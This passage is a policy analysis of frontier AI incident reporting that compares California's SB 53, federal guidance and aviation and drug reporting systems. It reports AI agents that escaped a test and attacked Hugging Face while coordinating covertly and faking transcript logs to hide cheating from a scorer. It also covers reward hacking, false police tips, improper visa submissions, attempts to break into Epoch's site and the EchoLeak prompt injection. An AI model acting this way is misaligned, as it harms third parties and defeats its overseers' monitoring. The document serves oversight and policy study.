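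Other disclosures were slow. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before it finished investigating. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

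A month would exceed the deadline in all three states, but only if the incident met their definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

### Anthropic's October disclosure

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on several "unintended" actions by its Claude models during tests. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there.

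The models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in this way. They submitted the first in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The State Department had not processed any of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

The single application in May was a near miss. If Anthropic had noticed it then, the company might have prevented the 19 in August. An agency could record the applications as 20 events or as one, which is the counting problem that Sidhu and colleagues identified.

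In a second case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) identifies the police department as Philadelphia's.

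Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Anthropic's instructions did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The Philadelphia police department said it had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation.

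The model sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. California's 15-day period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so Anthropic could have met such a deadline and still left the police uninformed for more than two months. A shorter deadline wouldn't help much with incidents like this one, because the company would have to monitor its tests more closely to detect them sooner.

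Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its report also describes models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data.

### The reports by Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

Tests run by outside evaluators can also go wrong. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, gave several agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, recounts that the agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They tried to find a way into the site and posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the website, but they returned to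 the real one twice.

Nobody was harmed, and both organizations published accounts on the same day. Trajectory described its own mistakes, including a gap in supervision when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: get consent from anyone a test might affect, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

SB 53 would not have required Trajectory to report even if someone had been hurt, because the duty falls on the company that developed the model. That company would have to report an incident involving its model once it learned of the incident, but it might never hear about another firm's test. The hacks of three companies in the Google incident also resulted from an outside laboratory's test. As more organizations run powerful agents, more incidents will begin where the developer can't see them.

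Neely argues that the evaluators were candid because each knew that the other would publish. This may well be right, but that pressure to be candid depends on the victim noticing the incident. Epoch studies AI and was well placed to recognize what had happened. A small business might see only odd traffic on its website. We also can't tell from two published reports how many evaluators had similar incidents and kept quiet.

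### What a count of zero means

Developers may have filed mandatory reports even though the public record shows none. Reports to Cal OES are confidential, and the office's first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. OpenAI's notification to the AI Office could count as a mandatory report, but only if the Hugging Face breach qualifies as a serious incident. Euronews described the information the AI Office received as voluntary.

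The first Californian summary may not be very informative. If the total is zero, readers won't know whether there were no serious incidents, or whether developers missed them or decided they didn't qualify. If the total is one or two, Cal OES will have trouble describing the incidents without revealing the companies involved, since few companies train models of this size. The FDA and European aviation authorities can publish useful totals because they have hundreds of thousands of reports to combine.

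### The federal response

No federal law clearly requires companies to report these breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. In late September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. After Anthropic's disclosure in October, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, went further, saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm.

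Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, describes this as a requirement, but there was not yet a procedure for meeting it. A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to alert federal officials.

The next day, the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published detailed guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, covering preparation, detection, response and recovery. The last three practices concern reporting and call on companies to coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

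The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. This definition is much broader than California's, as the table shows. The table's answers are inferences from public accounts of the incidents, except for the state's decision on Hugging Face.

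| Incident | Critical safety incident under SB 53? | Control incident under the federal practices? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to the state | Yes, the models left their test environment and attacked another company |
| Visa applications | No, nobody was hurt | Probably, the model used a real form in place of the practice one |
| False police tip | No, nobody was hurt | Debatable, since Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on web pages and had not ruled out forms |
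| Agents on Epoch's website | No, nobody was hurt | Probably, since an instruction never to give up is not an instruction to break in |

A doctor can report an adverse event without knowing what caused it, but a company can't classify a control incident without knowing why the agent acted as it did, because the definition excludes actions directed by an outside attacker. This is a weakness in the definition, since an agent following instructions that a hacker hid in a web page may look the same as an agent acting on its own. A company that waits until it is sure will report late, so it would do better to report first and classify the incident afterwards.

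Hoefer writes that under the practices, companies would also keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and analyze the root cause. This would give an analyst far more than the four items on California's list. The agencies also want companies to score the severity of incidents, but they leave a common scoring system to future work. Until one exists, incidents that different companies rate "severe" may not be comparable.

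### California's proposals

California has continued to pursue the Hugging Face breach without a mandatory report. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and later subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, arguing that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Other developers will have noticed that OpenAI disclosed the breach itself and was then sued over it.

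The state is also reconsidering its rules. Newsom's State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, led to a set of recommendations on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
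- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incidents and develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

The governor's office cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. But its summary doesn't specify which of these incidents a company would have to report under the expanded rules. A duty to report every control incident would bring in many reports that SB 53 now excludes.

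The recommendations are not law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027. New York and Illinois are due to start enforcing their own laws at about the same time, and those laws use essentially the same definition that the Hugging Face breach did not meet.

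## Which methods of analysis work on frontier AI reports

If California received 12 reports of critical safety incidents over the next few years, its analysts could read every one closely, but most of the FDA's statistical methods would be useless to them.

Analysts wouldn't need statistics for some kinds of incident. Someone taking the painkiller rofecoxib may have a heart attack by coincidence, but an AI agent doesn't break out of a test by coincidence. One confirmed report that an agent broke into a company's servers is enough to establish that this can happen, and analysts can then study why it happened and how often it might happen again. Harms such as fraud and suicide are more like heart attacks, because they also happen without AI.

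### Disproportionality with 12 reports

Suppose one developer filed 4 of the 12 reports, and 3 of those 4 concern loss of control over a model. Other developers filed the remaining 8, and 2 of those concern loss of control.

| | Loss of control | Other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All other developers | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 12 |

The reporting odds ratio is (3 × 6) / (1 × 2) = 9. That would be alarming for a drug with hundreds of reports, but here the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 144, so the data are compatible with no difference between the developers. If incident type were unrelated to developer, at least 3 of this developer's 4 reports would still concern loss of control about 15% of the time. And if an analyst reclassified one of the developer's three loss-of-control reports, the ratio would fall from 9 to 3.

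Shrinkage gives a more cautious result. The developer has 3 loss-of-control reports where 1.7 would be expected. For these numbers, the simple version of the FDA's method gives a score of about 1.6 with a lower limit of 0.5, which is below the usual threshold of 2 for the lower limit.

It wouldn't take many more reports to pass the odds ratio test. With 24 in the same proportions, the interval would be about 1.3 to 64. But the result wouldn't mean much, because, as with car crashes, a company that monitors more closely will report more. Analysts using a drug database compare each drug with thousands of others, so no single company's reporting habits matter much, but with five developers, one company's habits can determine the result. The reports also may not be independent. If all three losses of control came from the same hole in the same test environment, the formula would still count them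 as three separate pieces of evidence.

### What a larger database would need

Public databases already hold enough entries for these calculations. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 media reports in the AI Incident Database. One incident can have from 1 to 58 reports, so counting reports mostly measures news coverage. The reports also rarely explain what went wrong technically. The database's editors invite developers to respond, but only 5.8% of new incidents had a response.

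The AI Incident Database also lacks a single vocabulary for coding incidents; it hosts several, and Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. METR (2026) has a smaller collection of incidents involving AI agents, drawn from public documents, private reports from companies and cheating that METR saw in its own tests. Differences between developers in that collection would partly reflect how much each one had told METR.

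Reports from users are a more promising source. If California's public portal received thousands of reports a year, analysts could check whether an unusually large share of those about one chatbot involved, say, encouraging self-harm. As with drug reports, a high share would only be a reason to read those reports.

AI products also change much faster than drugs. A rofecoxib tablet from 2004 had the same active ingredient as one from 1999, but a chatbot may run on several models in a year. Analysts who pool reports across versions may average a dangerous version with a safe one, but separating the reports leaves fewer for each version.

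A useful report also has to describe the model's set-up, meaning its instructions and surrounding software, as well as its version number. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during a hacking test. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran in the set-up that customers get. The same model in two set-ups may therefore need to be treated as two different products in statistical analysis.

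### Separating exposure from harm

Analysts rarely know how much people use an AI system, but sometimes they can estimate it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose starting with a precise question: among a defined group with a defined opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happen in a given period? The analyst estimates exposure and total harm for two periods, divides harm by exposure, and classifies the trend:

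| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to tell, the analyst should answer "unclassifiable". Direct measurements rank highest as evidence, followed by estimates pieced together from several sources, then expert judgment. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate.

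Mengesha and colleagues tried this on conversations in which Americans told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The trend counts as "mitigating" because the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%, even though total harm grew.

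Counting the matching entries in the OECD's database of news stories would have shown a nearly tenfold rise, from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The estimates are much less reliable than they look. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the total by the share of bad answers in OpenAI's own tests, and they applied that share to every company's chatbots. The fall in harm per conversation therefore comes directly from OpenAI's test results. Those tests used "challenging" conversations, so the totals are probably too high. The assumed share of bad answers also dropped from 60% to 8% during 2025 as OpenAI changed its models, which a yearly figure doesn't show. Mengesha and colleagues' own simulation gave "mitigating" a probability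 of only 59%.

The framework would work better for incidents inside AI companies, because developers can count how many agents they ran, for how long and in what set-up. Mengesha and colleagues called the trend in cyberattacks unclassifiable, partly because attackers don't report their failures. A developer has records of the runs in which its agents misbehaved and the runs in which they didn't, so a regulator that asked for both could calculate how often the agents misbehaved.

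### Finding the cause of one incident

Assessors of a drug report ask whether the drug caused the event. With an AI agent, the logs often settle what the agent did, and the harder question is why it did it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods that accident investigators use for human error. They sort possible causes into three groups, each of which calls for different records:

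| Causes | What they include | Records that help most |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, feedback and training methods; the developer's standing instructions; the code that connects the model to its tools | Technical documentation, logs of changes between versions, logs from each component |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent came across | The user's request, the pages or files the agent read, the tools' versions, permissions and errors |
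| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

"Cognitive error" describes flawed behaviour and doesn't imply that the model has a humanlike mind. An incident can have causes in all three groups, and each cause may suggest a different remedy.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data. The software around the model neither filtered out the instructions nor blocked the data from leaving (system), and the email was in an inbox the assistant could read (context). The model either mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway (cognitive). Public information isn't enough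 to tell which. Investigators would need the email, the model's inputs and its written reasoning. The difference matters because marking more clearly which text comes from the user would help only in the first case.

That reasoning is often the best evidence available, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalized a model for writing about cheating, and it learned to cheat without writing about it.

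They want every report to include the exact model version, the tools involved and a redacted log. California's law doesn't require reports to include any of these. They also want companies to keep the complete logs and show them to investigators on request. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI, recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve.

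Log retention is a problem because companies often notice incidents late. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic deleted business customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, and it had agreed with some customers to store nothing. Anthropic took more than two months to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the police. That happened in an internal test, so the customer rules may not have applied, but if a customer's agent had sent the tip, the log could have been gone by the time anyone noticed.

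### Reruns in place of rechallenge

Rechallenge is often too dangerous for patients, but investigators of an AI incident can do something similar more safely by rerunning the task with the same model, instructions and tools in a sealed copy of the original environment. They can also repeat this hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time, which makes it more like a small trial than a rechallenge. If an agent broke out in 20 of 200 reruns with the original, impossible task but in only 2 of 200 with a solvable one, that would be strong evidence that the task's impossibility contributed to the breakout.

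If the agent behaves well in every rerun, investigators learn much less. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. If an agent breaks out in one run out of 1,000, 200 reruns have about an 18% chance of reproducing the breakout, and investigators would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Companies can record the random seed and the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choices are, but a rerun may still go differently if a website or tool responds differently.

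The model may also be unavailable. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that outside investigators therefore couldn't query it, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Restricting access to a model that has hacked another company is sensible, but a regulator that wants to rerun it would have to arrange secure access. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators use such models on the company's premises.

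A model may also recognize the rerun as a test and behave more carefully than it did the first time. Sealed copies of websites have dead links and no other visitors, which could reveal the test. This concern is reasonable because the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote at length about how an automated scorer might judge them. A rerun that reproduces the behaviour is therefore better evidence than one that doesn't.

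### The Hugging Face incident as a worked example

In the July test, OpenAI was measuring how well two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model, could exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a service from which they downloaded software. About 700 joined the attack.

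Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, both published on August 26. The table shows what a regulator could learn from them and what else it would have to request.

| Step | Public | A regulator would have to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A timeline and up to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning | The full transcripts, including those from before July 7 and after July 13 |
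| Matching | How the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack | The account names and credentials involved, and the name of another affected company |
| Calling back | What METR learned from nine OpenAI researchers | Who decided in June not to stop the test, and what they knew |
| Finding causes | The share of unsolved tasks and the rise of cheating in training | Full details of how OpenAI trained the research model |
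| Rerunning | Preliminary results with customers' safeguards switched on | Access to the research model and the original test environment |
| Scoring the risk | Which systems the agents reached | What they could have changed there, and why many agents stopped at once on July 12 |

Officials had to ask OpenAI for more details. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company in August, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

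#### Reading the records

NASA's method of having experts read each report is easy to apply to a dozen AI reports, but the records behind a single report can be enormous. METR's three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens (word fragments) long. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person working full time would need about 36 years to read them all.

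The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that a careful person would probably have avoided. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that a code change with an innocent-looking description was malicious.

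METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for this analysis, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. A regulator should use at least one model from a different developer and have people read a random sample of the transcripts.

It would also need models that aren't blocked from doing the work. Commercial models' usage policies blocked the analysis of attack commands in Hugging Face's own investigation, so the company switched to an open-weight model on its own servers, The Record reported. METR had the same problem until OpenAI gave it access without the cybersecurity filters.

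Even the logs need checking. Some agents, looking for ways to hide their cheating from the scorer, found how to make their transcripts display one command while the computer ran another. METR found such fakes in about 7% of its transcripts, and all of them were small, obvious experiments. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different runs or different logs, and a regulator should ask which.

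#### Matching the reports

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

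As with duplicate drug reports, rare details made the match possible. A regulator with a report from each company could have linked the two reports sooner, but only if both had included the stolen credentials, account names and server addresses. General descriptions such as "an intruder entered our servers" and "our agents left their test environment" share little wording.

A regulator could also match an incident with earlier near misses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes many at OpenAI. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) traces the missed chances back to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test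 did not need to be stopped.

On July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. It took the service offline, fixed the flaw it knew about, and resumed testing on July 7. The managers in charge of incident response had not understood why the message board mattered. As with the close calls near Washington's airport, people in the organization had the warnings, but nobody connected them.

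A duty to report near misses might have helped, but only with a short deadline. If the 15-day limit in California's law had applied to the July 5 discovery, OpenAI could have waited until July 20, nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

#### Calling back

ASRS analysts can telephone a pilot to clarify a report, and METR's investigation suggests that such follow-up is at least as useful with AI. METR had planned one two-day visit. It first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR's questions about how OpenAI had chosen them led to two more visits and a much fuller set. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent and not a stage of the attack.

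A regulator that received one written report and asked no follow-up questions would not have cleared up such misunderstandings. Regulators should also ask how the company selected the records, because a search for signs of intrusion will miss agents that helped in other ways.

#### Sorting the causes

Ezell and colleagues' three groups fit this incident well. The system factors include OpenAI's training of the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI later found that in one of the training runs that produced the model, agents had probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts more and more often, and that training had sometimes rewarded this.

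Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible, which was an important contextual factor. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. That is about four times the share we would expect if difficulty made no difference. Disproportionality analysis works much better here than on the 12 reports, because OpenAI had assigned the tasks and knew how many of each kind there were. But agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the message board, and hard tasks take longer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of working time. Rerunning the tasks with a fixed time limit could separate them.

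The cognitive errors are more surprising. The instructions clearly limited agents to using one specified flaw, and METR found that they recognized the attack as out of bounds and joined anyway. That is a failure of decision-making that clearer instructions might not have prevented. The agents also misunderstood the test. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, and attacked Hugging Face largely because they believed a scorer would check their methods. OpenAI's scorer did not, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

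OpenAI's test with the customers' set-up is the closest thing to a published rerun, and it suggests that the missing safeguards mattered a lot. But the test changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so it can't separate their effects. It may also have used a different model, because OpenAI had restricted access to the main research model in late July.

#### Scoring what could have happened

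European aviation authorities score an occurrence by the worst likely accident and by the barriers that remained. The worst likely accident is hard to estimate for AI. An aviation analyst can estimate possible deaths from the size of the aircraft, but the harm from a software breach has no such limit. One analyst might think the worst likely outcome was the theft of some test data, since the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer. Another might point out that on July 13 the agents altered a private copy of Hugging Face's code and proposed adding the change to the main version. Nobody merged it, but malicious code on a platform that so many developers use could have spread widely.

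No one has the accident data needed to weight the barriers, so adding up numerical scores for AI incidents would give a false impression of precision. A regulator could still have two analysts independently write down the worst outcome they consider likely and which barriers were left to prevent it, then discuss where they differ.

They would probably agree about the barriers in this case. OpenAI's isolation of the agents had failed, and it had switched off its usual cybersecurity filters for the test. The attack slowed on July 12, when many agents stopped for unknown reasons, and ended on July 13, when Hugging Face cut off access. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the breach came six days later.

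## Which institutional arrangements carry over to AI regulators

Investigators can read an AI agent's logs, question the engineers and rerun the task only if the company reports the incident, keeps the records and lets them in. Companies' willingness to do so depends partly on who receives the reports and what that body can do with them. Existing systems have made different choices:

| System | Who files | Who analyzes | Protection for filers | Near misses | Publication | Reports a year (readers needed) |
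|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Aviation staff, voluntarily | NASA | Enforcement can't use the report; penalties often waived | Included | De-identified narratives | About 119,000 (6) |
| European aviation | Staff, then their employers | Employers, then authorities | Staff protected from employers and some state proceedings | Mandatory if the risk is significant | Mostly totals | Almost 300,000 (14) |
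| FDA, drugs | Manufacturers; doctors and patients may | FDA | Voluntary reporters only | Mostly excluded | Coded data | About 1.1 million (52) |
| FDA, devices | Manufacturers and hospitals; others may | FDA | Voluntary reporters only | Manufacturers must report dangerous malfunctions | Redacted reports | About 1.8 million (83) |
| NHTSA | Named car companies | NHTSA | Some details kept confidential | Excluded | Monthly data, some narratives redacted | 9,574 expected (fewer than 1) |
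| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may | Cal OES | Exempt from public records requests | Only some deception by models | Yearly summary from 2027 | None publicly known |

The figures in brackets give the number of full-time staff needed to read every report once, at five minutes each. At that pace, one analyst could read about 21,600 reports a year. NHTSA plans to spend an average of 41 minutes on each report, so one of its analysts would handle only about 2,600.

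The aviation systems protect individuals who admit mistakes, while the FDA and NHTSA mostly require companies to report. Gailmard and colleagues write that the FDA's drug and device systems protect health professionals from civil liability for voluntary reports, and that the vaccine system also protects manufacturers. AI developers are in much the same position as device makers and car companies.

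### Learning or accountability

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studies nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and identifies seven choices that define a reporting system. The last two columns apply this list to ASRS and SB 53.

| Choice | Options | ASRS | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Some of both |
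| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Aviation staff to NASA | Developers and the public to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Everything short of an accident | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
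| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then erased | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Warnings and published narratives | Review, possible referral and a yearly summary |

A reporting system's policy goal limits its other design choices. A company is unlikely to volunteer damaging information to an agency that can fine it, so Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both to learn from incidents and to punish violations may need separate systems. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports, the FAA punishes violations and the NTSB investigates accidents. Wei and Heim also warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. Some FAA managers discouraged reports for this reason before the Washington collision.

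California has put both goals into one system. Cal OES is an emergency agency, but it can pass reports to other parts of the state government, and the attorney general has already sued OpenAI over an incident that the company itself disclosed. A separate, confidential system would let companies and their staff report problems that the law doesn't yet cover.

### What companies should have to report

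Gailmard and colleagues want mandatory reporting to start with narrowly defined, severe events, with voluntary reporting for other events. They expect that a broad reporting duty would overwhelm the agency and produce superficial compliance. Legislators could widen the definition later, as California did when it extended its data breach law to new kinds of sensitive information. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow list could draw scarce staff toward more speculative harms.

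In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a 2024 paper from Georgetown University's CSET, Dixon and Frase favour combining mandatory and voluntary reports with "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdog groups. Together these channels could cover minor incidents and near misses as well as disasters.

The two positions are fairly close, since both combine mandatory and voluntary reports. GovAI also wants the law to require companies to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

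Most of the important incidents of 2026 happened during tests and caused no harm that counts under SB 53, which supports GovAI's position. There is also support for Gailmard and colleagues' position, because the FDA received far more reports of device malfunctions than its analysts could read. Requiring reports of near misses makes sense only if companies can easily tell which ones qualify and the agency can read what they send.

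The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, has drafted a fairly precise definition for its proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited another organization's system without authorization
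- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorized

Companies would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and an event must be reported even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. This avoids a weakness in the federal definition of a control incident, which a company can't apply without knowing why the agent acted. The Hugging Face breach would clearly be reportable under SAFE. The visa applications are harder to classify, because anyone may fill out a public web form.

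AI regulators are unlikely to settle quickly on a definition of a reportable incident. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents were reportable, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

### Whether reporting should protect a company

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that developers withhold information that could increase their legal exposure. It proposes a "safe harbor" that would protect them from liability arising from their reports, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Gailmard and colleagues would protect companies that report promptly and openly from punitive enforcement, except in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct. GovAI more cautiously recommends a pilot.

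One objection to giving AI developers the protection that pilots receive for reporting mistakes is that it would shield some of the world's richest companies. A pilot who reports a mistake may be risking a career, while a developer may have profited from the decision that caused the incident. If the protection covered civil lawsuits, victims could also lose compensation.

Pilots have another reason to report. As a reader's comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* points out, air traffic controllers can see what an aircraft is doing without a report, but a regulator usually can't see what an AI agent is doing. A simple model shows why this matters. A company that cares only about money will report an incident if:

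cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being caught hiding it

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in fines and lawsuits, and being caught hiding it would cost $50 million. The company will report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20%. A safe harbor that halves the cost of reporting lowers this threshold to 10%, but so does doubling the cost of being caught. If the chance of discovery is only 2%, neither change is enough.

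The model leaves out that heavy penalties for hiding known incidents could lead a company to monitor its agents less, since it can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A safe harbor makes it less risky for the company to look for problems. But any protection needs to come with better ways to discover hidden incidents, such as GovAI's proposals that developers preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its operator.

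The limits on NASA's waiver would also suit AI companies. The state could waive its own fines for an inadvertent incident that a company reports promptly, while leaving victims free to sue. It could also exclude reckless conduct and let a company use the waiver only once every several years, so a developer whose agents escaped repeatedly would soon lose its protection.

As incident reporters, engineers at AI companies resemble pilots more than the companies do. SB 53 protects some insiders who raise concerns, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that it does so only for risks that meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophe. Outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. The law might not have covered an OpenAI engineer who worried in June about agents leaving each other messages.

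A reporting channel for engineers, run by a body that can't punish anyone, would be closer to ASRS than a safe harbor for companies would be. It should be confidential, not anonymous, so that analysts could call engineers with questions, as NASA's analysts call pilots. Hiding an engineer's identity from colleagues could be difficult, because only a few people may have worked on the test described in the report.

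### Who should investigate

GovAI argues that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced useful lessons but were too limited to answer important questions. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose the first transcripts METR saw, and METR depended on OpenAI for access. GovAI wants independent investigations to be mandatory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants regulators to check that companies fix the failures and share the lessons with other developers. EU law doesn't require outside investigations or routine sharing of lessons.

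Wei and Heim point to the NTSB as a model. It has no regulatory authority, so it isn't judging its own rules when it investigates. After the Washington collision, it could criticize the FAA's handling of earlier warnings, which would have been awkward for FAA investigators. The NTSB also lets outside experts and affected parties take part in investigations. Companies cooperate partly because taking part gives them access to information about the incident.

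Independent experts on AI may be hard to find. For example, by the time Carnegie's report on implementing SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (2026), came out, one author had moved to Anthropic, another to Cal OES, and one adviser to OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but they suggest that investigators will often have past or future ties to the companies they examine. Investigators should at least disclose these ties and stay out of cases involving a recent employer.

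### SAFE as an industry alternative

The companies behind SAFE want to run a learning system themselves. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters and cites ASRS as an example. SAFE would look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and publish guidance and tests that other companies could use.

Members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days when appropriate and describe their fixes within 90 days, roughly the schedule European airlines follow. They would also preserve the agents' instructions, actions and permissions.

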